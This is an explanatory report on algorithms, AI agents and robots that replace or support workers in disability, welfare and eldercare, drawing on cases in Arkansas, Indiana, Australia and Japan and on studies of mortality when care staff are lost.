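Individual appeals offered little protection. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported one legislator's figures, which showed that nine of the 281 people who appealed over two years won. A disability rights lawyer explained that people could win only by proving that the state had not given them adequate notice or that the nurse had recorded their answers wrongly. Doctors and nurses testified that some clients would probably die without more care, but those clients still lost. Human reviewers could correct the formula's inputs but not override its result.

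### What the Arkansas courts decided

In February 2017 state judge Wendell Griffen temporarily barred Arkansas from using the algorithm to cut the seven plaintiffs' hours, and the state's Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order that November. In May 2018 Griffen barred the state from using it for anyone, because officials had not given the public adequate notice before adopting it. A separate federal case led the state to give people better information about their cuts.

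The state court rulings were mainly about whether the state had given proper notice of the rule. They did not establish a right to a human decision or to a minimum number of hours of care. The state held public hearings and readopted the rule, and Judge Griffen lifted the ban in October 2018. The state replaced the algorithm in January 2019, after legislators had heard from the people it affected.

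The court order against the algorithm didn't bring back the nurses' discretion, and it left clients without a working system for allotting hours. The state stopped allotting hours to new clients, and by the end of August 2018, 1,869 of them were waiting and another 2,411 people were overdue for reassessment. An official said that in "several instances" people had gone into institutions while they waited. The plaintiffs' lawyers thought the nurses could start deciding again, but an official at CMS, which oversees Medicaid and helps pay for it, wrote that the agency "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

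The replacement also used an algorithm, though a simpler one. It classified 30% of the people on the programme as ineligible for any care, and many lost their care before they could appeal, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*. The state later settled a lawsuit over this for almost $500,000 and agreed to fix the appeals process.

Other states also combine a human interview with an automated decision. Emily Paul, who co-wrote a comparison of five states, told STAT (2025) that an assessor rates a person on more than 250 questions and an algorithm turns the ratings into a result. The five algorithms varied widely, so the same person might qualify for care in one state but not in another.

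### Deciding eligibility: Indiana's call centres

Indiana automated much more of the process. Its governor, Mitch Daniels, had called the state's welfare system the worst in America, with high error rates, fraud and very poor service. In December 2006 the state signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM. People would apply online or by phone instead of meeting a caseworker, and central offices would decide their cases. The Indiana Supreme Court's *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2016) lists aims including faster and more accurate decisions, less fraud and lower administrative costs.

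Problems appeared as soon as IBM's system opened in 12 counties, but the state extended it to 59 of its 92. Callers waited a long time, staff filed documents in the wrong categories, and application processing fell behind. Wu reports in *Welfare Cuts and Well-Being* that the system also had zero tolerance for errors and made people resubmit all their eligibility documents. A missing payslip could now end a family's benefits, whereas a caseworker who knew the family might have phoned to ask for it.

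Because a third of the counties kept their caseworkers, it is possible to estimate what the change did. Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, used records of nearly 3 million recipients to compare the two groups of counties before and after the switch. A year after automation, enrolment was lower than it would otherwise have been by:

| Programme | Reduction in enrolment |
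|---|---|
| Food stamps (SNAP) | 15% |
| Cash aid for families with children (TANF) | 24% |
| Medicaid | 4% |

The comparison is reliable only if enrolment in both groups of counties would have followed the same trend without the change. Wu and Meyer tested this assumption in several ways, and the results supported it. Some of the people who dropped out may not have qualified, and others may have given up because the process was too much trouble, so the reductions are not a count of wrongful denials.

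The system mostly put off less needy people among new applicants, but among people renewing their benefits, it removed those with lower incomes, less education and more disability. An average over both groups would not show this difference. Four years after the state scrapped the system, Medicaid enrolment in the affected counties was still 2% lower than in the others.

State officials praised the project while this was happening. In May 2008 the head of the welfare agency said it was serving more people, and faster, than ever before. That October another official gave IBM mostly nines and tens out of ten in a satisfaction survey. The claim about serving more people could well have been true, because a recession had begun and many more people needed help. Suppose food stamp enrolment rose by 30% in the counties with caseworkers and by 10.5% in the automated ones. Both would be serving more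 people than before, but the automated counties would be serving 15% fewer than they should have been.

The contract made mistakes easier to overlook because its penalties for inaccurate decisions would apply only once the system was running statewide, which never happened. Penalties for slow processing applied earlier, and IBM paid them while continuing to miss some of its targets. In 2009 CMS wrote to the state about complaints that people were losing coverage inappropriately and that denials did not properly explain the right to appeal. The state ended the contract that October, having paid IBM nearly $437 million, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Appeals court*.

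Indiana and IBM sued each other in 2010. The first judge ruled in 2012 that "neither party deserves to win this case" (quoted in Law360, 2012) and that the state owed IBM $52 million. The Indiana Supreme Court held in 2016 that IBM had breached the contract seriously enough to justify ending it, and that paying penalties did not excuse IBM's failures. The case ended with damages of $128 million for the state, or $78.2 million after subtracting what the state owed IBM, according to the Indiana Supreme Court's *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana* (2019). The damages covered the state's costs but not the losses of families who had gone without benefits.

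A modern AI system might avoid some of Indiana's problems. It could answer every call at once, read a badly scanned payslip and tell an applicant which document was missing. But it would not help much if the rules still required it to close a case over one small error and nobody had the authority to reopen it. Older software still causes problems. In Michigan, where the consulting firm Deloitte runs the Medicaid eligibility system, the state refused coverage to a seriously ill woman. The lawyer who helped overturn the decision blamed an IT error, according to KFF Health News' *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*.

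### Posts and relationships

None of these systems fully replaced the people who did the work. British social workers still sign off their notes, and assessors in Arkansas still visited clients. Indiana automated less than it had hoped, and much of the processing went back to caseworkers, according to JD Supra. Many of the people doing the work had moved from a local office to a call centre.

Wu and Meyer report that in 2004 Florida replaced caseworkers with online questionnaires, which allowed it to reduce its welfare staff. It then asked thousands of community organisations to give clients access to computers and help with their cases, with little funding or training. Some of the work had passed to people the state didn't have to pay, so a budget that counted only the state's own staff would have overstated the saving.

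Indiana's clients lost their relationship with a caseworker, even though no machine was meant to replace it. Clients who had dealt with a worker at the county office now spoke to whoever answered the phone. AI note-taking could have the opposite effect by letting social workers look at the client instead of a laptop. In Union County, 78% of staff said they felt more present with clients when using Beam's tool. That doesn't mean they helped clients more, but feeling more present is a plausible benefit of automating the paperwork and leaving the visit to a person.

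Bringing people back can be expensive. Indiana replaced IBM's system with a hybrid that kept some of the technology but returned decisions to local offices, with more staff and more face-to-face contact. The extra cost of that change made up $125 million of the $128 million in damages. One justice objected that the hybrid was a better and more expensive service than IBM had agreed to provide, so the figure probably overstates the cost of IBM's failure. It still indicates what a state may have to spend to restore human contact after removing it.

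## What has AI replaced in the care of older people?

Machines still do very little of the physical work of eldercare, such as washing, feeding and lifting people. They have taken over more of the checking between those tasks, through sensors, alarms and phone calls. In Australia, an algorithm now sets how much home care an older person gets.

### Australia's assessment algorithm

Support at Home is the Australian government's home care programme for older people. A trained assessor visits or phones the applicant and enters their answers in software called the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then sets the applicant's funding level and another their priority in the queue. Under current law the assessor cannot change either result, even if it seems clinically wrong, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The article summarises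 an October report by the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government.

Lauren Liao writes in an explainer for families that early guidance from the health department had promised assessors an override. Officials told a Senate inquiry that the decision to remove it was made in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The change took effect on November 1, 2025. Lynda Henderson, a consultant who served on the working group that helped design the tool, called the result a fundamental betrayal of what the group had intended, according to the Australian aged care news site HelloCare (2026).

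The algorithm replaces the assessors' judgement, but people still carry out the assessments. In December 2024 the department awarded A$1.5 billion in five-year contracts for assessments, according to the Australian National Audit Office. That is about A$300 million a year. An assessor costs the same whether or not they may override the result, so any large saving has to come from the care packages, as it did in Arkansas. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026) accepts that the government wanted the tool to make assessments consistent, but concludes that features like this also ration access and limit federal spending.

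It is much less clear how often the algorithm is wrong. The Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box" and found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, but did not test whether the tool's results were clinically correct. The Nationals Victoria, the state branch of an opposition party, says in one statement that requests for review rose nearly sixfold in a year, and in another that the algorithm rated only 129 people as urgent out of more than 100,000 assessed. But a new programme with new rules would probably bring more requests for review anyway, and 129 is too low only if clinicians would have rated many more people as urgent.

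The two sides also disagree about testing. The opposition says officials admitted that the current algorithm had no live trial before its launch. The department points to 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023, and to more than 200,000 assessments that it used to revise the algorithm. Both accounts can be true, because the Ombudsman found that the trials involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. A trial of one version is weak evidence about the next, which was also a problem with Tessa, the eating disorder chatbot.

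Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* notes that the tool combines 11 instruments and argues that their errors compound. They may, but independent errors can also partly cancel out when scores are added. The article's more serious point is that no studies examine how well these assessments predict the services people go on to use or what happens to them. To test this, clinicians could assess a sample of the same people without seeing the algorithm's results, and researchers could then follow those for whom the two assessments differed.

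There is a reasonable case against an override. The department says money for aged care is limited and standard rules share it out fairly. If assessors could raise anyone's funding level, two people with the same needs might again get different packages, and under a fixed budget somebody else would wait longer. In October 2025 about 113,150 people were already waiting just for an assessment, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days.

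The case for letting assessors override the tool is that no formula can foresee everyone's circumstances. One petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, describes a person with a brain tumour who moved from level 3 of 4 under the old system to level 3 of 8 under the new one, and could no longer afford the physiotherapy that kept them walking. This is one family's account, and an assessor might have reached the same result. But if assessors could override the tool and had to record their reasons, the government would learn where clinicians think it fails. If most overrides raised funding for people with brain tumours, for example, the formula would probably need correcting.

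So far the department has instead let assessors reopen and amend a finished assessment, which critics call a workaround in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. The change resembles the appeals in Arkansas, where reviewers could correct the inputs to the formula but not its result. It also gives assessors who disagree with a result a reason to adjust the answers until the result changes, which would make the data unreliable. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of that year. A parliamentary committee has recommended letting clinicians override the algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026).

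### Sensors, alarms and short visits

Sensors and alarms replace checks on older people, such as the night round in a nursing home, or a warden's knock on the door or a careworker's short visit in someone's own home.

The oldest device of this kind is the pendant alarm. Hamblin reports that about 1.4 million people in the UK use one. Pressing the button calls a monitoring centre, where an operator talks to the person and then sends a relative, a response team or an ambulance. England has 158 of these centres. In sheltered housing, response teams took over the out-of-hours help that wardens living on site used to give. The warden's job disappeared, but alarms created jobs for installers, operators and responders. Many operators' jobs are stressful, insecure and badly paid.

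The operators also provide company, though nobody bought the alarm for that. In fieldwork with 60 older people and their carers, Hamblin's team found that some users pressed the button because they wanted to talk to someone, and had become close to staff they had never met. A council that replaced the operators with an automated system might count those calls as false alarms and see the lower cost of handling them as a success.

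Councils have since tried ordinary smart speakers. One council gave them to 50 people, partly to reduce the number of short care visits, and reported savings of more than £66,000, or £1,320 per person. At the £25 an hour that English councils pay on average for homecare, £1,320 would buy each person about 53 hours of care, or 211 visits of 15 minutes. The council considered the pilot a success, but the savings figure doesn't show what a careworker would have noticed on those visits.

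The saving may also shrink as such a scheme grows. A commissioner at the same council warned that people need a lot of ongoing help to use the speakers. Another council gave wearable devices to 300 older people, but when the supplier upgraded its system, the council didn't have enough staff to guide them all through the changes. At the time of Hamblin's research, no smart speaker was connected to a monitoring centre, so if someone fell and told the speaker to phone their daughter, and she didn't pick up, nobody else would know.

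*Technology and homecare in the UK* (Hamblin, Burns and Goodlad, 2023) draws on 34 interviews with people from homecare companies, technology firms and councils. Some interviewees proposed replacing short "checking" visits with video calls or sensors. None wanted machines to replace careworkers completely, and one council official worried that a cheaper device would lead to isolation that "bites you later on". Technology can also cut the cost of a visit without replacing anyone. Some providers electronically logged careworkers' arrivals and departures, which let councils pay for 13 minutes and 34 seconds instead of 15 minutes.

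The same researchers studied four homecare companies more closely and found that new technology sometimes gave staff extra tasks. Their fieldwork dates from 2019 and 2020, and newer systems may be easier to use. But there is still little good evidence that the technology saves money. *AI in care* (2025), by the Centre for Care, a British research centre, concludes that people have assumed the financial benefits of digital technology in care rather than demonstrated them.

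Sensors probably detect falls faster than people do. If staff do a round every two hours, a resident who falls will lie on the floor for an hour on average before anyone comes, while a working sensor could raise the alarm within a minute. But on those rounds a care worker might also turn a resident to prevent bedsores, change a wet pad or offer a drink. A home that adds sensors and keeps doing those tasks has improved its care, but if it drops the rounds because it has sensors, residents may be worse off even though staff reach them sooner when they fall.

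### Calls, companions and AI nurses

Some AI systems talk with older people to keep them company or check on them. CareCall, from the South Korean internet company Naver, phones people who live alone and asks how they are. Hyodol, also from South Korea, is a talking doll, and ElliQ is a tabletop companion that New York State has given to older residents. These products could replace welfare calls by council workers or volunteers, or visits from people with time to chat. Where nobody was calling or visiting, they provide contact that was missing.

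An AI companion's effect on loneliness is separate from its effect on health and safety. It could make a widower feel much less alone without making him any less likely to fall or forget his tablets. It could also help protect his health without easing his loneliness, for example by detecting that he has stopped eating but boring him with its questions. A good loneliness score is a real benefit, but it does not justify cancelling a visit meant to check that he was well.

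Loneliness scores can also mislead, especially when the seller or the agency that bought the product collects them. Suppose an agency gives an AI companion to 100 people, 40 return it, and 54 of the remaining 60 say they feel less lonely. The agency could truthfully report that 90% of users said they felt less lonely, although only 54% of the people who received the companion said so. Some of those 54 might also have felt better because a friendly person came to set it up.

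Trials with a comparison group can deal with both problems. Paro, a robotic baby seal, has been in European nursing homes for about 15 years, and residents often enjoy it. But Social Europe's *Robots in social care* (2024) reports that studies in Australia, Japan and Denmark found no difference between Paro and a comparable soft toy. The article is openly sceptical of care robots and was written by people with ties to public service unions. Paro cannot hold a conversation, so these results don't settle whether newer companions work, but they are a good reason to test a talking companion against something cheaper, such as a weekly call from a volunteer.

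Hippocratic AI, an American company, has marketed AI agents that phone patients, as nurses do, at an hourly price below a nurse's wage. The evidence it offers for their safety comes largely from its own tests. Nurses' unions reply that software cannot replace the judgement of a nurse who is with the patient. This is a strong objection to using an agent at the bedside, but a weaker one to using it for routine reminder calls, because a nurse on the phone could not see the patient either.

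The difference in hourly price overstates what an institution would save, because some calls will still need a nurse. Suppose a nurse costs $40 an hour, an AI agent costs $10, and a clinic has to make 100 ten-minute calls.

| Who makes the calls | Cost of the calls | Cost of nurses' follow-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | $667 | – | $667 |
| Agent that passes 10 patients to a nurse for 15 minutes each | $167 | $100 | $267 |
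| Agent that passes 40 patients to a nurse for 15 minutes each | $167 | $400 | $567 |

The agent's hourly price is 75% lower than the nurse's in both cases, but the clinic saves 60% in the first and only 15% in the second. The clinic saves another $10 for each patient the agent does not pass on to a nurse. A clinic under financial pressure therefore has a reason to prefer an agent that rarely passes patients on, which is dangerous when the agent is phoning frail people. Buyers should ask someone other than the vendor how many patients the agent failed to pass on when they needed a nurse.

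### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

The best evidence on robots and jobs in eldercare comes from Japan, and it suggests that machines do not simply replace staff. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) examines 857 nursing homes that answered a national survey in 2017. About a quarter used at least one robot, defined broadly to include sensors that detect when a resident has left the bed.

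| Type of robot | What it helps with | Homes using it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Noticing falls and people getting out of bed | 14.9% |
| Transfer | Moving people, for instance from bed to wheelchair | 7.7% |
| Mobility | Helping residents walk, bathe or use the toilet | 5.3% |
| Communication | Comfort and conversation | 2.8% |

Comparing nursing homes with and without robots could mislead, because a home badly short of staff might be more likely to buy a robot. The researchers therefore used differences in subsidies. Japan's prefectures, its regional governments, planned to subsidise very different numbers of robots per nursing home, and these differences seemed unrelated to local labour markets. The researchers estimated how much these plans raised a home's chance of having a robot, then checked whether homes with a higher chance for this reason also had more staff.

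Robots led to an estimated 28% more care workers and 39% more nurses. Managers were also less likely to call staff retention a problem. All of the growth was in "non-regular" jobs, which are often part-time and have fewer benefits. The estimates for regular staff were negative, but too uncertain to show a real fall.

The estimated effect is hard to take literally. The average home had 42 care workers, so a 28% increase means about 12 more people, while the subsidy was typically no more than 100,000 yen (about $1,000) per robot. In the simple comparison, homes with robots had only 3–8% more staff. Eggleston and her colleagues suggest that this comparison understates the effect because homes that struggle to hire also tend to buy robots. That is plausible, but the bias would have to be large to explain the gap between the two estimates.

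The survey also counted people instead of hours, so more staff need not mean more care. For example, a home with 30 regular care workers on 40 hours a week and 12 part-timers on 20 hours provides 1,440 hours of care a week. If it cut its regular staff to 24 and doubled its part-timers to 24, it would employ 14% more people but still provide 1,440 hours. Residents would also have more care workers to get used to. The study does not establish that this happened.

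*Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, an earlier version of the study by Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, found that robots lowered regular nurses' monthly wages. The researchers thought this was consistent with a lighter burden of care. If nurses were working fewer night shifts, some would have welcomed the change, but others would have missed the money.

*Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, from Stanford's Shorenstein Asia-Pacific Research Center, announced the study's publication in August 2026. The second half of that headline goes too far, because the main results cover staffing, retention, revenue and the hiring of immigrants, but not residents' health.

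A second study, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024), did measure it, using the researchers' own surveys from 2020 and 2022. It found that robots took over a larger share of certain tasks and that care workers moved to tasks that need a "human touch". In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers report that doubling the number of monitoring robots, from an average of 7.7 per home, was associated with about 3% more caregivers, or 1.2 people. This number is much more believable. Homes with more robots, especially monitoring robots, also used restraints less and had fewer cases of bedsores.

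Robots that help residents move around were associated with more falls, perhaps because frail people tried to do more for themselves. Some may have thought the extra freedom was worth the risk. These are all associations, and the robots may not be the cause, since a home with a good new manager might buy robots, hire staff and prevent bedsores in the same year. The results are still encouraging, and they measure harm to residents rather than residents' opinions of the robots.

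### Why the homes did not cut staff

Japan's payment rules would seem to reward cutting staff, because the government fixes the price of care. The law requires one care worker or nurse for every three residents, but the average long-stay home had one for every 1.2. That ratio overstates staffing because it includes part-time staff, but many homes could probably still have cut posts legally.

The labour shortage is the most obvious reason the homes did not replace workers with robots. Care had about twice as many openings per applicant as the Japanese economy as a whole, and a third of the homes had trouble keeping staff. Such a home may gain more from a robot that spares a worker's back and helps keep her in the job than from one that replaces her. The homes were also all nonprofits, as the law requires, and because they couldn't compete on price, they had to compete on things like location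 and perceived quality.

A robot could already be cheap compared with a worker's wages. Care workers in Japan earned an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, so a 200,000-yen device cost about as much as five weeks of full-time pay for one worker, and a subsidy could halve that. The same devices might have led to job cuts if workers had been easier to find, or if owners had wanted a quick profit, as some private equity firms do. The Japanese result may therefore not apply to the United States, which has repealed its federal minimum staffing rule for nursing homes.

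### Why other researchers saw more work

Researchers who watched robots in use formed a much worse impression. James Wright, an ethnographer who spent time in Japanese care homes, found that robots gave staff more tasks, took some of the skill out of their work and raised overall costs. One resident learned to take the fur off Paro, an expensive robotic seal, and staff had to protect it from her. Cathrine Hasse found that staff scheduled Paro's use and began to feel that comforting a resident themselves might look old-fashioned. Hamblin, who reviews both studies, calls this kind of work "machine babysitting".

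The two bodies of research mostly concern different machines, so they conflict less than they appear to. Wright and Hasse observed robots meant to entertain or comfort people, which few Japanese homes had in 2017. Monitoring sensors were about five times as common. A sensor can save a care worker an unnecessary check at night, while the robot seal was something she had to guard.

The extra work of looking after the robots could even explain part of the extra staff. The improvement in retention counts against this, because people don't usually stay in a job that a machine has made more tiresome. So does a survey of more than 700 managers in January 2020, in which 86% agreed that wearable lifting robots reduced workers' physical burden and 72% agreed that monitoring robots relieved their mental stress. But care workers would be a better source than managers, who choose the robots and don't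 have to wear them.

### Lifting, washing and feeding

Most lifting robots in these homes still needed a worker. Some are worn by the worker, and others take part of the resident's weight while the worker guides the move. Social Europe reports that robots for physical care can take more work to set up and supervise than the routine task they are meant to replace. If the robots improve, one person might be able to do a lift that now takes two, which could mean fewer injuries or fewer staff.

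Robots in general are improving quickly. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. The same month, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reported in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* that the best general-purpose language model it tested controlled a simulated humanoid successfully in 61 of 100 attempts.

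These are impressive results, but neither test involved touching a person. A 96% success rate would be far too low for lifting people. The average long-stay home in the Japanese study had 62 residents, so if each needed four lifts a day, the robot would fail about ten times a day. If it dropped someone, it couldn't just try again, as it could with a car part, because the person might have broken a hip. During washing or feeding, the person may flinch, choke or change their mind, and the robot would have to notice and stop.

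Care workers seem to make much the same distinction. Social Europe describes a Finnish survey of 3,800 care workers, who were most willing to accept robots for tasks that involve no direct care and least willing for tasks that involve touch. A robot that can pack car parts might already be able to carry laundry or restock a cupboard. That would give staff more time with residents, unless the home cut their hours to match.

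## How much harm follows when care loses staff?

Few trials have replaced care workers with AI and then followed the clients. The evidence is better for care that lost staff for other reasons, such as a new owner cutting costs or a law that drew nurses away from work. Most of it comes from nursing homes, where deaths are common enough to measure.

### Private equity in American nursing homes

A private equity firm buys a company mostly with borrowed money, which the company itself then owes. The firm tries to raise the company's value quickly and usually sells it within three to seven years. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) examines how such buyouts affected nursing home patients. It uses records from about 12,400 for-profit homes, including 1,674 that private equity firms bought, and covers 4.2 million Medicare patients on short stays,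 usually after a hospital procedure. About one in six of these patients died during the stay or within 90 days of leaving.

A simple before-and-after comparison suggests that buyouts raised deaths by about 2%. But the homes took in healthier patients after a buyout, which should have lowered the death rate, so the comparison probably understates the harm.

The researchers got around the problem by using distance. People tend to choose a nursing home near where they live, and half of these patients went to one within 4.8 miles. For each patient, they took the distance to the nearest private equity home and subtracted the distance to the nearest other home. A patient with a low number is more likely to go to a private equity home, but there is no obvious reason she should be sicker.

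In the half of patients with the lower numbers, 24% went to a private equity home, compared with 4% in the other half. Suppose the death rate was 0.4 percentage points higher in the first half. If the extra 20% of patients who went to a private equity home account for that difference, their risk must have risen by 2 points (0.4 ÷ 0.2). The full analysis is more elaborate but also gave a rise of about 2 points, or 11%, which implies about 22,500 extra deaths over twelve years. An earlier version of the study, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?* (2021), estimated a 10% rise and 20,150 extra deaths.

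Gupta and colleagues tested several other explanations. They compared each home with itself over time, so lasting differences between homes cannot explain the result. Patients who lived relatively near private equity homes were about as old and as ill as those who lived further away. When the researchers pretended that each buyout had happened earlier, they found almost no effect, so deaths were not already rising before the buyouts. The effect remained when they looked only at large chains that stayed the same size, which suggests that it came from the change of owner, not from homes joining chains.

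Some doubt remains because nobody can prove that distance affects deaths only through the choice of home. Private equity firms also chose which homes to buy, so the result may not apply to homes they did not buy.

### How much of that was staffing?

After a buyout, nursing assistants and licensed practical nurses, who give most of the hands-on care, spent about five minutes less per day on each patient, a 2.8% drop. Registered nurses, who have more training, spent about 10% more time, but they work a small share of the hours, so total staffing fell by 1.2%.

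Those five minutes explain only a small part of the rise in deaths. Gupta and colleagues cite a Californian study in which an extra hour of frontline care per day reduced deaths by 15%. At that rate, losing five minutes would raise deaths by about 1.25%, roughly a ninth of the 11%. Other changes must account for the rest. The homes kept some patients longer, which paid well because Medicare covers the full cost of the first 20 days. Their interest payments more than tripled. The earlier version of the study also found that patients were 50% more likely to receive antipsychotic drugs, which are discouraged for older people because of a link to higher mortality. The 11% is therefore an estimate of the effect of an owner with strong reasons to cut costs, not of losing a few aides.

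In private equity homes, deaths rose by about 14% among lower-risk patients and 8% among higher-risk ones. A likely reason is that very ill patients depend more on registered nurses, whose hours increased and whose numbers regulators watch closely. Healthier patients depend more on aides to help them to the toilet, keep them moving and prevent infections. Some patients fared no worse in these homes, and a few may have done slightly better.

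### The industry's reply

The American Investment Council, which represents private equity investors, called the findings "inconsistent with other recent academic research", according to Quartz's *Nursing homes owned by private equity have higher death rates*. It cited a 2018 paper that did not find worse performance in private equity homes and a working paper that found fewer Covid-19 outbreaks in them. Constantine Yannelis, a co-author of the study, replied that other research had found that Covid-19 deaths in private equity homes were in line with the rest of the industry, but that the homes had less protective equipment.

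Gupta and colleagues discuss other evidence that conflicts with theirs. A study of five chains in Ohio also used distance to account for differences between patients, and found little sign that quality had declined. But it followed long-stay residents and did not examine deaths, so both results could be right. Another study found that private equity increased nurse staffing where homes faced a lot of competition and reduced it where they faced little. The adoption condition would predict this, since a home whose patients can go elsewhere loses more by treating them badly.

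### Danish nurses on parental leave

Private equity changes many things about a nursing home at once, but homes in Denmark lost nurses for a reason unrelated to their owners or finances. From 1994, any parent could take up to a year of paid leave for each child under nine. Almost all Danish nurses were women, and many took the leave. Among nurses with a baby under one, the share away from work rose from 3% to about 23% in a year.

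Hospitals and nursing homes replaced the nursing assistants who went on parental leave but not the nurses, who needed a licence and whose pay was set by national agreements. *The Returns to Nursing* (Friedrich and Hackmann, 2021) estimates that hospitals lost 15% of their nurses and nursing homes 10%. Each 1% fall in nurse numbers raised the yearly death rate among nursing home residents aged 85 and over by 1.9%, according to Medical Xpress' *Generous parental leave leads to staff shortages, nursing home deaths* (2021). If the effect is proportional, a 10% loss meant about 19% more deaths in this group. An earlier version of the paper (Friedrich and Hackmann, 2017) gave a lower figure of 13%, using a different measure of deaths.

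The method compares counties that lost different shares of their nurses. Suppose 20% of the nurses in one county's homes have young children, compared with 10% in another's, and a tenth of these eligible nurses take leave. The first county loses 2% of its nurses and the second 1%. Residents' health does not otherwise depend on whether their nurses have young children, so if deaths rise more in the first county after 1994, the missing nurses are the most likely cause.

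Before the reform, nursing home deaths followed similar trends in counties with many eligible nurses and counties with few. Afterwards, total deaths among the very old also rose more in the counties with many eligible nurses, so people were not simply dying in nursing homes instead of in hospital or at home.

The records also suggest how residents were harmed. More of them died of heart, circulatory and lung diseases that a hospital could have treated, while homes sent fewer of their sickest residents to hospital. Friedrich said in Kellogg Insight's *Nursing Shortages Cause Real Harm to Patients. Policymakers Should Pay Attention* (2021) that nurses under time pressure monitor patients less carefully and miss acute conditions.

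Hospitals lost a larger share of their nurses than nursing homes did. More hospital patients had to be readmitted, but hospital deaths did not rise. One reason may be that hospitals had a doctor for about every three nurses. Nursing homes had one for every 300, so when a nurse there missed something, there was usually nobody else to notice it.

The study compares only about 15 counties, and its data are about 30 years old. In the 2017 version, the number of nurses in nursing homes fell almost seven times as much as the researchers' measure of leave predicted. The researchers suggest that many nurses never came back from leave and that some overworked colleagues also quit, but something else may also have happened in those counties.

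If the estimates are right, cutting nurses costs society more than it saves. Medical Xpress reports that saving a year of a resident's life costs $17,600. The 2017 version values a year of life at 85 at about $62,000, allowing for poor health. A home that cuts nurses would save $17,600 for every $62,000 of harm, and it would profit from the cut if its internalised share, θ, were below 0.28.

### Does more money bring more staff?

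Higher payments can bring staff back. Hackmann (2019), in *Incentivizing Better Quality of Care*, estimates that raising Medicaid's rates by 10% would lead nursing homes to employ 8.7% more skilled nurses per resident. Increasing competition between homes would have much less effect.

Hackmann made the estimate by fitting a model of the industry to data from Pennsylvania, using differences in the rates that homes received. Homes with higher rates may differ in other ways, which the model can account for only through its assumptions. The data are from 2000 to 2002, according to The Journalist's Resource. The American Economic Association notes that assisted living has since taken over the care of many healthier people, so homes might respond differently today.

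A higher payment rate does not require a nursing home to hire more staff, so some American states have paid subsidies tied directly to spending on staff. *Staffing subsidies and the quality of care in nursing homes* (2015) reports that these subsidies raised staffing by only about 1% on average, but that fewer residents had worsening pressure sores. These states may also have been trying to improve care in other ways, which could explain some of the improvement.

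### Outsourced care in England

Goodair and Reeves (2022), in *Outsourcing health-care services to the private sector and treatable mortality rates*, examined what happened when the National Health Service paid for-profit companies to provide more of its care. They collected data on 645,674 payments made by 173 regional health boards between 2013 and 2020. When the share going to for-profit companies rose by one percentage point, deaths from treatable causes rose by 0.38% the following year. They attribute 557 extra deaths to the growth in outsourcing, with a plausible range of 153 to 961.

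The researchers compared each region with itself over time and allowed for changes in income, unemployment and public spending. They also looked at deaths that public health measures could have prevented but that the outsourced services were not responsible for. These deaths showed no significant link to outsourcing, though they should have risen too if outsourcing had merely coincided with worsening health. A follow-up study, *‘Two sides of the same coin’?*, found that cuts in public funding did not explain the result either.

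This evidence is still weaker than the Danish study. Regions chose how much to outsource, and Goodair and Reeves warn that their findings do not necessarily show cause and effect. They did not know which services the companies provided or whether those companies employed fewer staff. *Value-based care as a solution to resolve the open debate* cites contrary results from other countries. In Spain, for example, heart bypass patients were less likely to die in outsourced hospitals, and in Sweden, outsourcing primary care was associated with fewer avoidable hospital admissions overall.

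Social care in England has gone much further towards private provision. Bach-Mortensen, Goodair and Degli Esposti (2024), in *Involuntary closures of for-profit care homes in England*, found that 804 of the 816 care homes that the regulator had forced to close since 2011 were for-profit. Most English care homes are for-profit, and if the share is about 85%, we would expect them to account for roughly 690 of the closures even if ownership made no difference. The actual number is still much higher. Goodair, McManus and colleagues (2024), in *How outsourcing has contributed to England’s social care crisis*, add that quality is worse when private companies take over existing public services, which makes it less likely that the difference arises only because private companies run homes in harder places.

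### Do these results apply to AI?

None of these studies tested software as a substitute for the missing staff. Suppose that losing some staff would cause H extra deaths if nothing replaced them. Software does a share s of the protective work those staff did, and its own errors cause N further deaths. The total number of extra deaths is then:

(1 − s)H + N

In an invented example, a group of nursing homes has 1,000 residents over 85, of whom 320 would die in a normal year, and loses 10% of its nurses. If the Danish estimate applies, that loss would cause about 61 more deaths.

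| What the software does | s | N | Extra deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 61 |
| Half of the lost work | 0.5 | 0 | about 30 |
| Half of the lost work, but with serious errors | 0.5 | 40 | about 70 |
| All of the lost work, and it also notices dangers that nurses would have missed | 1 | −20 | −20 |

There are good reasons to think software could prevent some of the harm. Danish residents seem to have died because nobody noticed they were getting worse, and a sensor that tracks breathing and pulse all night might detect the decline. An employer that plans a replacement can also choose which tasks to give to software, while Danish homes lost whichever nurses had young children. In Japanese nursing homes that used more monitoring robots without cutting staff, residents had fewer bedsores.

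But besides noticing problems, the Danish nurses judged how serious each one was and helped decide whether the resident should go to hospital. An alarm does little good if the home no longer has anyone who can make these judgments.

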